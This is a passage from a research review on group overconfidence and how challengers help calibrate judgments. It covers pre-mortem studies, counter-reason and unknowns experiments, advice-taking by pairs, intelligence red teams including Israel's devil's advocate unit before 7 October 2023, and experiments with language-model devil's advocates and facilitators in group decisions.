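Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, ran the first direct test of how a pre-mortem affects confidence. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five procedures. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The cons-only comparison is more informative because both groups looked only for problems, and the main difference was that the pre-mortem group assumed failure was certain.

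The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. A real pre-mortem also ends with a search for fixes, so a team might regain much of the confidence it has just lost, perhaps rightly if the fixes are good. But the experiment had no outcome to compare with the students' confidence, so it can't show whether the fall or the recovery was justified.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports two small experiments in which students were shown a university's plan for a possible security breach. The plan required everybody to change their email password within five days or lose access to the network. In the first experiment, 53 students imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, and only they differed from the students who did the unrelated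 task. The second experiment compared pre-mortems by individuals with pre-mortems by groups and found no reliable difference in confidence. With 43 students, it could have detected only a large difference, so it is weak evidence on whether a panel should do the exercise together.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some then did a pre-mortem, explaining an imagined failure. Others explained an imagined success, explained an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing extra. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. It did not affect whether people tried to improve their results, for example by doing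 more research.

People who did a pre-mortem also put more of the blame for their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Gandhi and colleagues treat this as a bias, and it probably is one when someone is trying to improve a plan, because they can't change those things. But it may be useful when estimating a probability. Injuries and luck can decide basketball games, so a forecaster who remembers this has a good reason to be less sure.

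The best-replicated finding here is that a pre-mortem lowers confidence. Klein helped run the 2010 experiment, and Veinott worked on both that experiment and the student comparison, so the agreement of a separate team is important evidence. These studies compared confidence levels with each other, not with how often people were right, so it remains unclear whether the lower confidence is better calibrated. Lower confidence would have made the Canadian intelligence office's forecasts worse, for example.

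There is a little evidence on what teams do after a pre-mortem. In a field test, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using either a pre-mortem or the standard military method of evaluating a plan. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and took no longer to plan or finish. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports less encouraging results. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, each did a pre-mortem early in a year-long project to make a game. They came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

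### Writing down reasons against one's own answer

Research on individuals has the advantage of questions with known answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they neglect evidence against the answer they have chosen. They gave volunteers ten general-knowledge questions with two options each, for example whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. On ten further questions, the volunteers had to write down all the reasons they could find for and against both options before they answered. The results for the 68 people whose answers were usable were:

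| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Calibration did improve here. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, but only 2.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 4 came from more correct answers, although that increase was not statistically reliable by itself. Some people may have changed their minds after looking at their lists, which is a better outcome than only feeling less sure.

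The volunteers had listed reasons on both sides, so Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment to test which kind had helped. They had 200 people choose an answer and then write the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason did not change calibration, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, but writing one of each did not reliably improve it. People usually conclude from this that only counter-reasons work.

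The evidence that counter-reasons reduce overconfidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Koriat and colleagues' calibration measure, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.015 to 0.009 among people who wrote a counter-reason and from 0.012 to 0.006 among those who wrote both a supporting reason and a counter-reason. The two improvements were the same size, but only one was statistically significant. Overconfidence itself fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points with a counter-reason, but this change was not statistically significant. The stronger result is that writing supporting reasons did not help, because it rules out the explanation that any extra effort would have improved calibration.

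People found it hard to write reasons against their own answers. Of the 66 who had to give one, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote one reason for and one against, the reason against often only qualified the reason for. Asking another 44 people to write both reasons before choosing did not help. Someone else might supply the missing objection more easily, which is perhaps the best argument for giving the job to a challenger.

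In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer closely followed the strength of their reasons for it and was unrelated to the strength of their reasons against it. This matters for resolution because writing counter-reasons seems to have made people less sure in general, without making them least sure of the answers with the most evidence against them. A challenger could point out those answers.

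Psychologists call these techniques "considering the opposite", or "considering the alternative" when there are several other possibilities. Explaining an alternative outcome can make people's judgments less biased even if it isn't the opposite one, apparently because it prompts them to think of further possibilities on their own.

Asking one person for many reasons may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after learning their grades. The effect on biases such as misplaced confidence depended on both what the thoughts were about and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. A group may avoid this problem by dividing the list among its members. The game developers' teams had about seven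 members each, so their long lists needed fewer than three distinct reasons per person.

Researchers have had difficulty replicating the original result, according to *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007), which cites work by Fischhoff (one of the original team) and MacGregor in 1982 and by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka in 1992. Sieck and colleagues kept the basic idea but changed the method. They believe that people settle on whichever option looks more familiar, build an explanation of why it is true and hardly consider the other. So they asked people to judge the probability of each option separately, as if it were the only one on the page. Confidence and overconfidence fell in both of their experiments.

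A panel could use this procedure. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, and the panel gives infection 90%. If the members then consider the autoimmune disease by itself and give it 30%, the two figures add up to 120%, so at least one must be too high. Scaling both down proportionally to total 100% would lower infection to 75% without anyone having to argue against it.

### Asking what is unknown

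Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns* (2015) that people are overconfident partly because they overlook missing evidence. Whereas a counter-reason is evidence for a different answer, an unknown is a missing fact that could support either side, so noticing it should move a judge's estimate toward the middle of the probability scale. For example, the hospital panel might realise that nobody has asked whether the patient has recently travelled.

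Walters and colleagues compared considering the alternative with listing unknowns in a study of 254 participants, who answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons in favor of options they had rejected. Another wrote down two pieces of missing information that would have helped. A third wrote nothing and was overconfident by 23.5 points. Listing unknowns reduced this to 15.5 points and, judging by the statistical tests, did so entirely by lowering confidence. Considering the alternative reduced it to 17.2 points, a reduction just short of statistical significance. This came from a rise in accuracy from 37.6% to 44.2%, while confidence did not change. Considering the alternative may therefore be more useful to a panel that can still change its answer.

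A follow-up with 250 people tested whether considering the unknowns improves calibration or just lowers everyone's confidence. Without any prompt, people were overconfident in four of the nine subjects tested and well calibrated or underconfident in the other five. Listing unknowns cut overconfidence in the first group of subjects from 15.3 to 6.8 points. In the other five, underconfidence rose only from 2.6 to 3.9 points, whereas it would have reached about 11 points if the prompt had lowered confidence by the same 8.5 points in every subject.

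A calibration challenger should likewise raise doubt mainly where confidence is misplaced, but the difference between the two kinds of subject narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Walters is firmer in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence*, where he writes that considering the unknowns reduced confidence only when it was misplaced. His team did find lower overconfidence in both experiments, so the main effect has been replicated once, though by the same researchers. Considering the alternative did worse in the follow-up, cutting overconfidence only from 4.5 to 3.4 points. This is another disappointing result for Koriat's technique, though the gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

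The prompt also works only if the judge knows enough to recognise what information is missing. Walters and colleagues give the example of estimating whether Iraq had nuclear weapons. An analyst who knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium can realise, when asked, that she has no information about it, but a novice who doesn't know this will not. The prompt is therefore better suited to expert panels than to an outside challenger, who may not know which gaps the experts would recognise. To persuade someone else, Walters and colleagues suspect that arguing for a concrete alternative works better.

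Neither technique is an obvious fit for ranges. A panel that estimates a drug's cost at between 40 and 60 million dollars has no single alternative to consider. Walters and colleagues suggest that listing unknowns might widen such ranges, but they did not test this. Park and Budescu (2023), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, instead combined the ranges that several people had given, and found that several simple rules for doing this can reduce the usual overconfidence. For example, suppose three members give ranges of 40 to 60, 55 to 70 and 30 to 45. Each looks precise, but the second and third do not overlap. A range from the lowest figure to the highest, 30 to 70, reflects that disagreement. Averaging the ends gives about 42 to 58, which is no wider than a typical member's range but depends less on any one person's error. Both methods change the group's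 range without anyone having to persuade a member to feel less certain.

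## Do red teams and outsiders change what insiders conclude?

A devil's advocate is usually a member of the group, argues during its meeting and knows roughly what everyone else there knows. A red team is a separate unit whose members have their own time to work on the problem, can examine the underlying evidence themselves, and typically report to someone above the people whose work they test. The name comes from Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Many red teams now break into computer systems to test their security, but the ones relevant to calibration test judgments and plans.

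A red team should be able to avoid two weaknesses of devil's advocates, because it has time to build a strong case and may find facts the group lacks. For example, it could spend two days with the feverish patient's records and discover a trip abroad that nobody on the hospital panel had asked about. But by the time the red team reports, the panel has usually reached a conclusion. The panel then receives the challenge as outside advice, which groups seem to use less than individuals do.

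### Pairs and outside estimates

In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson (2012) reports an experiment she ran with Jennifer Mueller. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, population and commerce, either alone or in pairs after discussion. They then saw another person's or pair's estimates and could revise their own. In each of the two rounds, they started with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for every percentage point of error, so ignoring good advice cost them money.

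Individuals gave the outside estimates an average weight of advice of 0.32, and pairs gave them 0.20. At those weights, an individual who first said 40% and then saw an estimate of 60% would move to about 46%, while a pair would move to 44%. The pairs were marginally more accurate at first but lost this advantage after the revisions. Minson calculated that the pairs' final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did. The pairs were also more confident, but no better at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was closer to the truth.

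Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that working together makes people stubborn. Critics argued in the same journal that a pair should give an outsider less weight. If everyone involved is equally knowledgeable and has formed an opinion independently, each opinion deserves an equal share, so an individual should give one adviser a weight of 1/2 and a pair should give one adviser 1/3. When the adviser was a single person, individuals gave the advice a weight of 0.32 and pairs gave it 0.19. By this standard both were about equally reluctant, since each gave the advice roughly 60% of the weight it deserved.

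Minson and Mueller replied that a pair's estimate did not combine two independent opinions, because the partners had talked before either committed to a number. The pairs' estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked alone gave an error of 34.4. By their figures, a pair with a single adviser should have given the advice a weight of about 0.53. Like the physicians who all read the same X-ray, two people who have talked their way to one view may know little more than one person does.

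The critics then ran three experiments with a total of 799 students, and the results suggest that both sides were partly right. Some pairs wrote down separate estimates before talking, and others started talking immediately. On the original questions, the average error was 14.2 points for pairs that wrote first, 15.3 for pairs that talked immediately and 16.2 for individuals. Both kinds of pair therefore had some reason to trust their own estimates more than individuals did, and the pairs that wrote first had more reason. Yet both gave advice almost the same weight, about two thirds of the weight individuals gave it. They seem to have relied on a general belief that pairs judge better than individuals, without noticing how far this was true of their own pair.

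Higher confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference between pairs and individuals in these later experiments. Most of the pairs' resistance to outsiders apparently had some other source, so a calibration challenger that lowers a panel's confidence may not make it much more willing to listen.

A larger panel might be harder still to move. If the same pattern holds for a group of N people, the expected weight is:

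Group's weight of advice = 1/(N + 1) × (individual's weight of advice / 0.5)

An individual who gives an adviser a weight of 0.30 is giving 0.6 times the equal share of 1/2. At the same discount, a panel of five would give one adviser a weight of 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10, so a panel at 90% that heard a challenger argue for 70% would end at 88%. This figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only pairs. The advisers also supplied only numbers, and a red team that has spent two days on the evidence deserves more weight than that.

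A red team can also explain its reasons, but this may not help. In a 2011 online discussion of Minson and Mueller's *The cost of collaboration*, an early presentation of the same research, Minson described unpublished work in which people had to consider a peer's reasons explicitly. They gave the peer's estimate even less weight than usual, because they thought the peer's reasons were worse than their own.

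### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have tried to make challenge a routine part of analysis. They train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for making reasoning explicit and open to criticism. Some techniques expose assumptions, some attack the current view (as devil's advocacy does), and some generate new scenarios. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, analysts list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and look above all for evidence that contradicts an explanation. The hospital panel would find that the fever fits both infection and autoimmune disease, so it doesn't help them choose, while the two negative blood cultures count against infection.

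American agencies greatly expanded their use of these techniques after they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. But Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that none of the agencies they studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few experiments they could find had mixed results:

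- The Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments in 2000. Testing hypotheses in a structured way made analysts much more accurate in one of them but had little effect in the other.
- In 2004 the Mitre Corporation found that the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among people with no professional background in intelligence.
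- Two experiments by Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters of the technique reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which will happen.

The Mitre result is the most discouraging for expert panels, although the experiment tested individuals and involved no group discussion.

Artner and colleagues also reviewed 63 intelligence documents, of which 18 visibly used or mentioned a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. However, the reviewers judged the quality of the reasoning and did not check which forecasts came true, and analysts who choose such techniques may already be more open-minded. In one CIA paper, a Team A and a Team B argued for different political outcomes in a foreign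 country. The reviewers complained that the paper did not make clear whether the analysts really disagreed, which seems a fair criticism given Nemeth's experiments on authentic dissent.

Official guidance on when to use a challenger is sensible but untested. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a US Army handbook's advice that devil's advocacy is particularly useful when analysts seem unanimous on a critical issue. Such a group most needs a challenge, but it may not respond to one. In the escalation experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues, the benefit appeared in groups that had both an advocate and a real disagreement.

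### Israel's devil's advocate unit before October 2023

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to dispute its prevailing assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite is true", and is known in English as the Devil's Advocate Unit. It is closer to a red team than to a devil's advocate because it is a standing unit with access to senior leaders.

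In September 2023, most Israeli leaders believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet there and would not risk a war. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head challenged this belief four times. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence assessment on the 26th, and made his case again to the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations. Hamas's attack on southern Israel on 7 October surprised the country.

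The unit was weak by then. Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *7 October* that it had lost officers, its commander held a lower rank than before, and it had "lost its relevance". Hanauer and Connell describe a staff of one civilian and a few reservists, but they doubt that any amount of resources would have persuaded leaders so reluctant to believe anything that contradicted their view.

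What happened to other warnings supports that doubt. A non-commissioned officer in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was training to carry out a captured attack plan, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". According to Bar, the heads of military intelligence asked to brief the security cabinet on the growing danger of war, and political leaders blocked them. No senior leader is known to have asked for a sceptical analysis of the intelligence on Gaza until the chief of staff did so a few hours before the attack.

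This case shows that leaders can ignore a red team that has access to them, but it is much harder to tell how good the team's challenge was. The unit's head gave his account in a letter two months after the attack. He had predicted a confrontation, which could have meant something much smaller than the assault that came, and the published accounts attach no probability to his warning. Hanauer and Connell point out that Israeli analysts expressed their concerns in many different ways, whereas American agencies tie their phrases to percentages, with "very likely" meaning roughly 80%. Without a number, nobody can score the warning or say how far it differed from the official view.

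The case also lacks a comparison group. Inquiries follow disasters, so we hear about warnings that leaders should have heeded but rarely about attacks that a red team predicted and that never came. We also hear little about warnings that worked, because a deterred attack may leave little trace.

Suppose an agency issues 100 assessments, and five are wrong. A red team that must challenge everything will challenge all five, so it can point to a warning after every failure. But only 5% of the assessments it challenges are wrong, the same rate leaders would have expected without it. They could reasonably ignore the objection itself, though not any new evidence the team found. If the team instead challenges only 20 assessments, including four of the five wrong ones, 20% of the challenged assessments are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the rest. Without such a tally for the Israeli unit, the case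 cannot show whether leaders ignored a discerning challenger or one that objected to everything.

### Superforecasters against experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on risks such as artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, so the superforecasters had an incentive to persuade, which an appointed devil's advocate often lacks. Even so, the organisers reported in 2023 that neither group had changed the other's views much on the long-term risks.

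By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. On these, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public. The experts therefore had no good reason to dismiss the superforecasters for lacking specialist knowledge, or to defer to them. If two sides are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each should move about halfway toward the other.

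However, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their errors were not entirely independent. An outsider who shares a panel's blind spot will make the panel more confident without making it more accurate. Thirty-eight questions is also a small sample, especially if several depend on the same trend, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about risks that play out over a century. The groups could also be equally accurate but differ in calibration, if the less calibrated group had better resolution.

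### The outside view

Even without an outsider, a panel can take the outside view, which means starting a forecast from the record of similar cases and only then adjusting for the details of the present one. Suppose 60 of the last 100 patients with the same symptoms had an infection. The odds of infection are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. A panel that is 90% sure is claiming odds of 9. To justify that, the panel would need other evidence that is six times as likely in patients with an infection as in patients without one.

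A challenger can ask the panel what evidence supports its estimate. If the panel starts at 60% and its best evidence is a test result that is three times as likely with an infection as without one, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%. Stronger evidence could have supported a figure above 90%. Asking for evidence is more useful than a general appeal for humility because it produces a figure. The challenger can also use the panel's past forecasts. If its 90% claims have come true 70% of the time, 70% is a reasonable starting point for its next 90% claim.

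It is hard to decide which cases are similar. If the panel counts only patients who also had two negative blood cultures, perhaps 30% had an infection, and the same test result puts the probability of infection at 56% instead of 82%. This narrower group resembles the patient more closely but may contain very few people. Experts can disagree about which group to use, and a confident panel may prefer the one that supports its conclusion.

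Past cases can also mislead. Hamas used tunnels extensively in 2014 and fired 4,300 rockets in 2021, and Hanauer and Connell describe how Israeli intelligence then concentrated on tunnels and rockets and neglected Hamas's ground fighters. A forecaster who started from Hamas's earlier attacks would have made the same mistake. One who started from surprise attacks on countries that felt secure, such as the 1973 attack on Israel, might have worried more, but such attacks are rare, and the right comparison is easier to pick afterwards. The outside view works better for diagnoses, budgets and deadlines, where there are many past cases to count.

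### Getting a panel to listen

Some experimental evidence suggests that the timing of a challenge matters. In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) gave individuals and two-person teams advice on 15 general-knowledge questions. Half of the teams had to agree on an answer before they received the advice, and the experimenters prevented the rest from agreeing. Larson and colleagues predicted that teams that had already agreed would discount advice more than individuals did, and that teams that had not agreed, and whose members held rather different opinions, would discount it less. The results supported most of the study's hypotheses, and Larson and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus closes people's minds. If so, a red team would do better to report before the panel has settled on its estimate.

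Early advice could also make a group's judgment worse if the adviser's number is poor. In the 2011 discussion of Minson and Mueller's work, Minson expected that advice given before a pair had made its joint judgment would act as an anchor, pulling the pair toward the adviser's number. Panel members could write down their own estimates before reading the red team's, which would at least preserve a record of their independent views. In the students' experiments, this step made pairs more accurate but no more willing to take advice.

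A proven record is a better qualification for an outsider than distance from the panel. The members of the public in the tournament's baseline were outsiders too, and they did worse than the experts. Independence also matters, because a panel that picks its own challenger may pick a friendly one and take the agreement as confirmation. Minson mentioned research suggesting that people do not realise how little they learn when someone similar to them agrees.

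Advice on how to organise red teams rests mostly on the opinion of practitioners, who recommend enough staff, a senior commander and direct access to leaders. These recommendations are plausible, but none of the studies here compared red teams with and without these advantages. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, argues that agencies should train all their analysts in structured techniques instead of depending on "lone designated contrarians". It also recommends a protected channel through which junior staff can send dissenting views to leaders when normal procedures fail to consider them. The training might lead more analysts to challenge conclusions, but the experiments that Artner and colleagues found give only weak grounds for expecting it to improve judgments. The channel might have helped the non-commissioned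 officer whose warning sounded imaginary to her superior, but it would have helped the head of the Devil's Advocate Unit less, because by his own account his two notes had already gone to all the decision-makers.

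## What happens when an AI challenges a group during its discussion?

An AI system can join a discussion while opinions are still forming, whereas a red team usually reports after a panel has reached its view. Researchers have tested this with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, mostly in online chats between strangers. In the most successful experiment, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer rose from about a third to more than half. In others, the AI changed the discussion but not the group's decision. Researchers did not ask members in any of these experiments how likely their answer was to be right, so the results are only indirect evidence on calibration.

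### Arguing against the group or against an algorithm

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member read a defendant's profile, made a private prediction and then saw the prediction of an algorithm called RiskComp. After a discussion, the members predicted again, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

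The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment's cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The groups did not know about this gap, so they had to work out when to trust the algorithm.

In most of the groups, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo also acted as a devil's advocate, and the members knew its role. It argued against either the majority's initial prediction or RiskComp's prediction. In some groups it posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent. In others it checked whether each new message supported the prediction it opposed, and replied only when one did.

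Only the interactive advocate against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points at most, and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Since the researchers compared four versions with the control groups, one such result could well be luck. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants covered in RiskComp's training. For other defendants, where a challenge was most needed, the advocate did not reliably stop groups from accepting wrong predictions.

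Arguing against the majority had no reliable effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not convincing enough, or that members lost confidence and became less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp, which fits the second explanation. A current model might argue better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, but Nemeth's devil's advocates had little effect even with carefully scripted arguments.

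Another reason for caution about the version that worked is that it sometimes supported the majority. Each prediction had only two possible answers, so the advocate against RiskComp argued for the majority's answer whenever RiskComp and the majority disagreed. It argued for the same answer as an advocate against the majority only when RiskComp and the majority agreed. Its success is therefore not clear evidence that an AI can talk a group out of its own view. People may also find it easier to reject an algorithm's prediction than to admit that they were wrong themselves.

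Groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members gave their own performance the lowest ratings, an average of 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. If these members had been overconfident, their self-assessment moved in the right direction while their accuracy improved. However, a rating out of 5 is not a probability, so it can't be compared with the share of correct predictions. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument made people uncomfortable. An organisation that chose its challenger by asking members how well the meeting had gone would probably have rejected the version that helped most.

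Members reasonably complained that the advocate sometimes repeated itself, and one participant responded by ignoring it. It also kept bringing up details missing from the profiles, such as the severity and context of a battery charge. This resembles the lists of unknowns that reduced overconfidence in the experiments by Walters and colleagues. But these groups had to answer yes or no, so they could not respond to missing evidence by choosing a less extreme probability, as a panel that states its confidence in numbers could.

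### A facilitator that summarises, prompts and argues

Two years later, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, obtained a much larger improvement. They recruited 414 people online, formed 138 groups of three, and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The task was a hidden profile. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or publications, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member alone saw two more. The exceptional ratings were distributed like this:

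| Exceptional ratings seen by | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore had reason to prefer a different candidate, and they could establish that A was the best only by combining their facts. A third of the groups discussed the choice without help. Another third had an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group. In the remaining groups, each member had their own AI facilitator that wrote only to them.

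The facilitator could do three things: summarise the ratings that members had mentioned, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or act as devil's advocate. It worked as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages.
2. When it found one, a language model (GPT-5) scored a summary, a nudge and a counterargument from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 received a second set of instructions and wrote that message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stayed silent.
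4. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded its message and scored the conversation again. If not, it delivered the message.

The scoring instructions favoured a summary when people were discussing several attributes at once or repeating themselves. They favoured a nudge when one or two people dominated, or when a member had not named any specific attribute. They favoured a counterargument when all three members agreed quickly and nobody objected, but not when the members already disagreed or had only just started.

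Suppose Member 2 writes that B has three exceptional ratings, and the others immediately agree to choose B. The model might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 55 and a counterargument at 85. It would name B as the group's current choice, pick a rival such as C, and make the best case for C from the ratings already in the chat. That case would be wrong, because A is the best candidate, but it could still help if it prompted Member 1 to mention A's exceptional teaching, just as mistaken human dissenters helped the groups that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team studied.

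The facilitator had no information about the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best, but its instructions listed the attributes that each member alone could see. For example, one member alone knew about mentoring and teaching. The facilitator could therefore direct each question to the member who had the relevant information, an advantage that a challenger on a real panel would usually lack.

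Without an AI facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A, about the success rate expected from choosing at random. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so, and the figure was the same for group and private facilitators. The difference between groups with and without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

It is much less clear that the counterarguments were responsible, because Córdova and colleagues tested all three interventions together. Nearly everyone with a facilitator received a summary. Among people with a group facilitator, 76% received counterarguments and 59% received nudges, compared with 56% and 22% of those with a private one. Yet both kinds of facilitator had the same success rate. This hints that the summaries produced much of the effect, but the system sent counterarguments to groups that agreed quickly, and such groups may differ from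 others in ways that also affect their success. A researcher could settle the question by giving some groups only summaries and others only counterarguments.

The facilitators had a fairly modest effect on how much private information members shared. Unaided groups revealed an average of 1.7 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 2.3 in groups with a group facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not reliably higher than the unaided average, although their members spent less of the discussion repeating facts everyone already knew. Córdova and colleagues suspect that private messages made people take other members' facts more seriously.

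Agreement changed more. For a given number of messages, both kinds of facilitator increased messages of agreement, such as "I can agree with A too", by nearly 60%. The odds of a unanimous vote more than quadrupled. These increases are surprising because the system includes a devil's advocate. Only a unanimous vote for A counted as a success, so part of the improvement may have come from groups in which two members already preferred A and the third joined them.

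More agreement could also mean more groups united behind a wrong answer, which a calibration challenger needs to avoid. If half of the unaided groups voted unanimously, the odds ratio of 4.11 for private facilitators implies that about 80% of groups with such facilitators would do so. The share of groups unanimous for B or C, the wrong candidates, would then rise from 17% to 24%. But if 70% of the unaided groups were unanimous, the share united behind a wrong candidate would fall slightly, from 37% to 34%.

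Córdova and colleagues recorded members' choices before and after the discussion and their ratings of the workload, the group's process and the facilitator, but did not measure confidence. The size of the improvement still allows a rough inference about overconfidence. With three candidates, someone who picks the likeliest one should be at least 33% sure, so the unaided groups had almost no room to be underconfident. Success rose by 24 percentage points with the facilitator, so overconfidence could have grown only if the facilitator had also raised average confidence by more than 24 points, which would be a very large effect. The facilitators therefore probably reduced overconfidence on this task, but by improving the answers rather than by making members less sure.

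That inference may not carry over to an expert panel. The participants were strangers who typed to each other for about eight minutes and never met again. They had no reputations to defend, no leader to please and no earlier conclusion to protect. They also began with different favourites, unlike the unanimous panels that most need a challenger. Córdova and colleagues say it is unclear how the facilitator would work in a standing team.

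Participants preferred the group facilitator to the private one on seven of the eight questions about its usefulness. On the eighth, which asked whether it raised useful alternatives or counterarguments, the difference narrowly missed significance. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. That objection would probably be stronger on a panel whose members have to justify their conclusion to others.

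### More facts without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which the facilitator did not argue. Each of 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The members of each group held 30 facts between them. If a good fact counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member saw at the start favoured Myloria, so everyone had reason to begin with the same wrong choice.

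Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained human participant or the language model GPT-4o. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of each city's advantages and disadvantages.

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups without help. One reason may be that the AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Some participants appreciated these reminders, and others felt pressured.

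The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with the AI, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet if the groups with the AI had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about its rivals. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members stayed attached to their first preference and interpreted new facts in light of it.

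For these groups, a useful challenger would have pointed to the gap between their evidence and their conclusion. If the chat contained five points for Eldoron and two for Myloria, the challenger could have asked, without any outside knowledge, why the group still preferred Myloria. Alsobay and colleagues kept the AI from making recommendations so that the group would feel the decision was its own.

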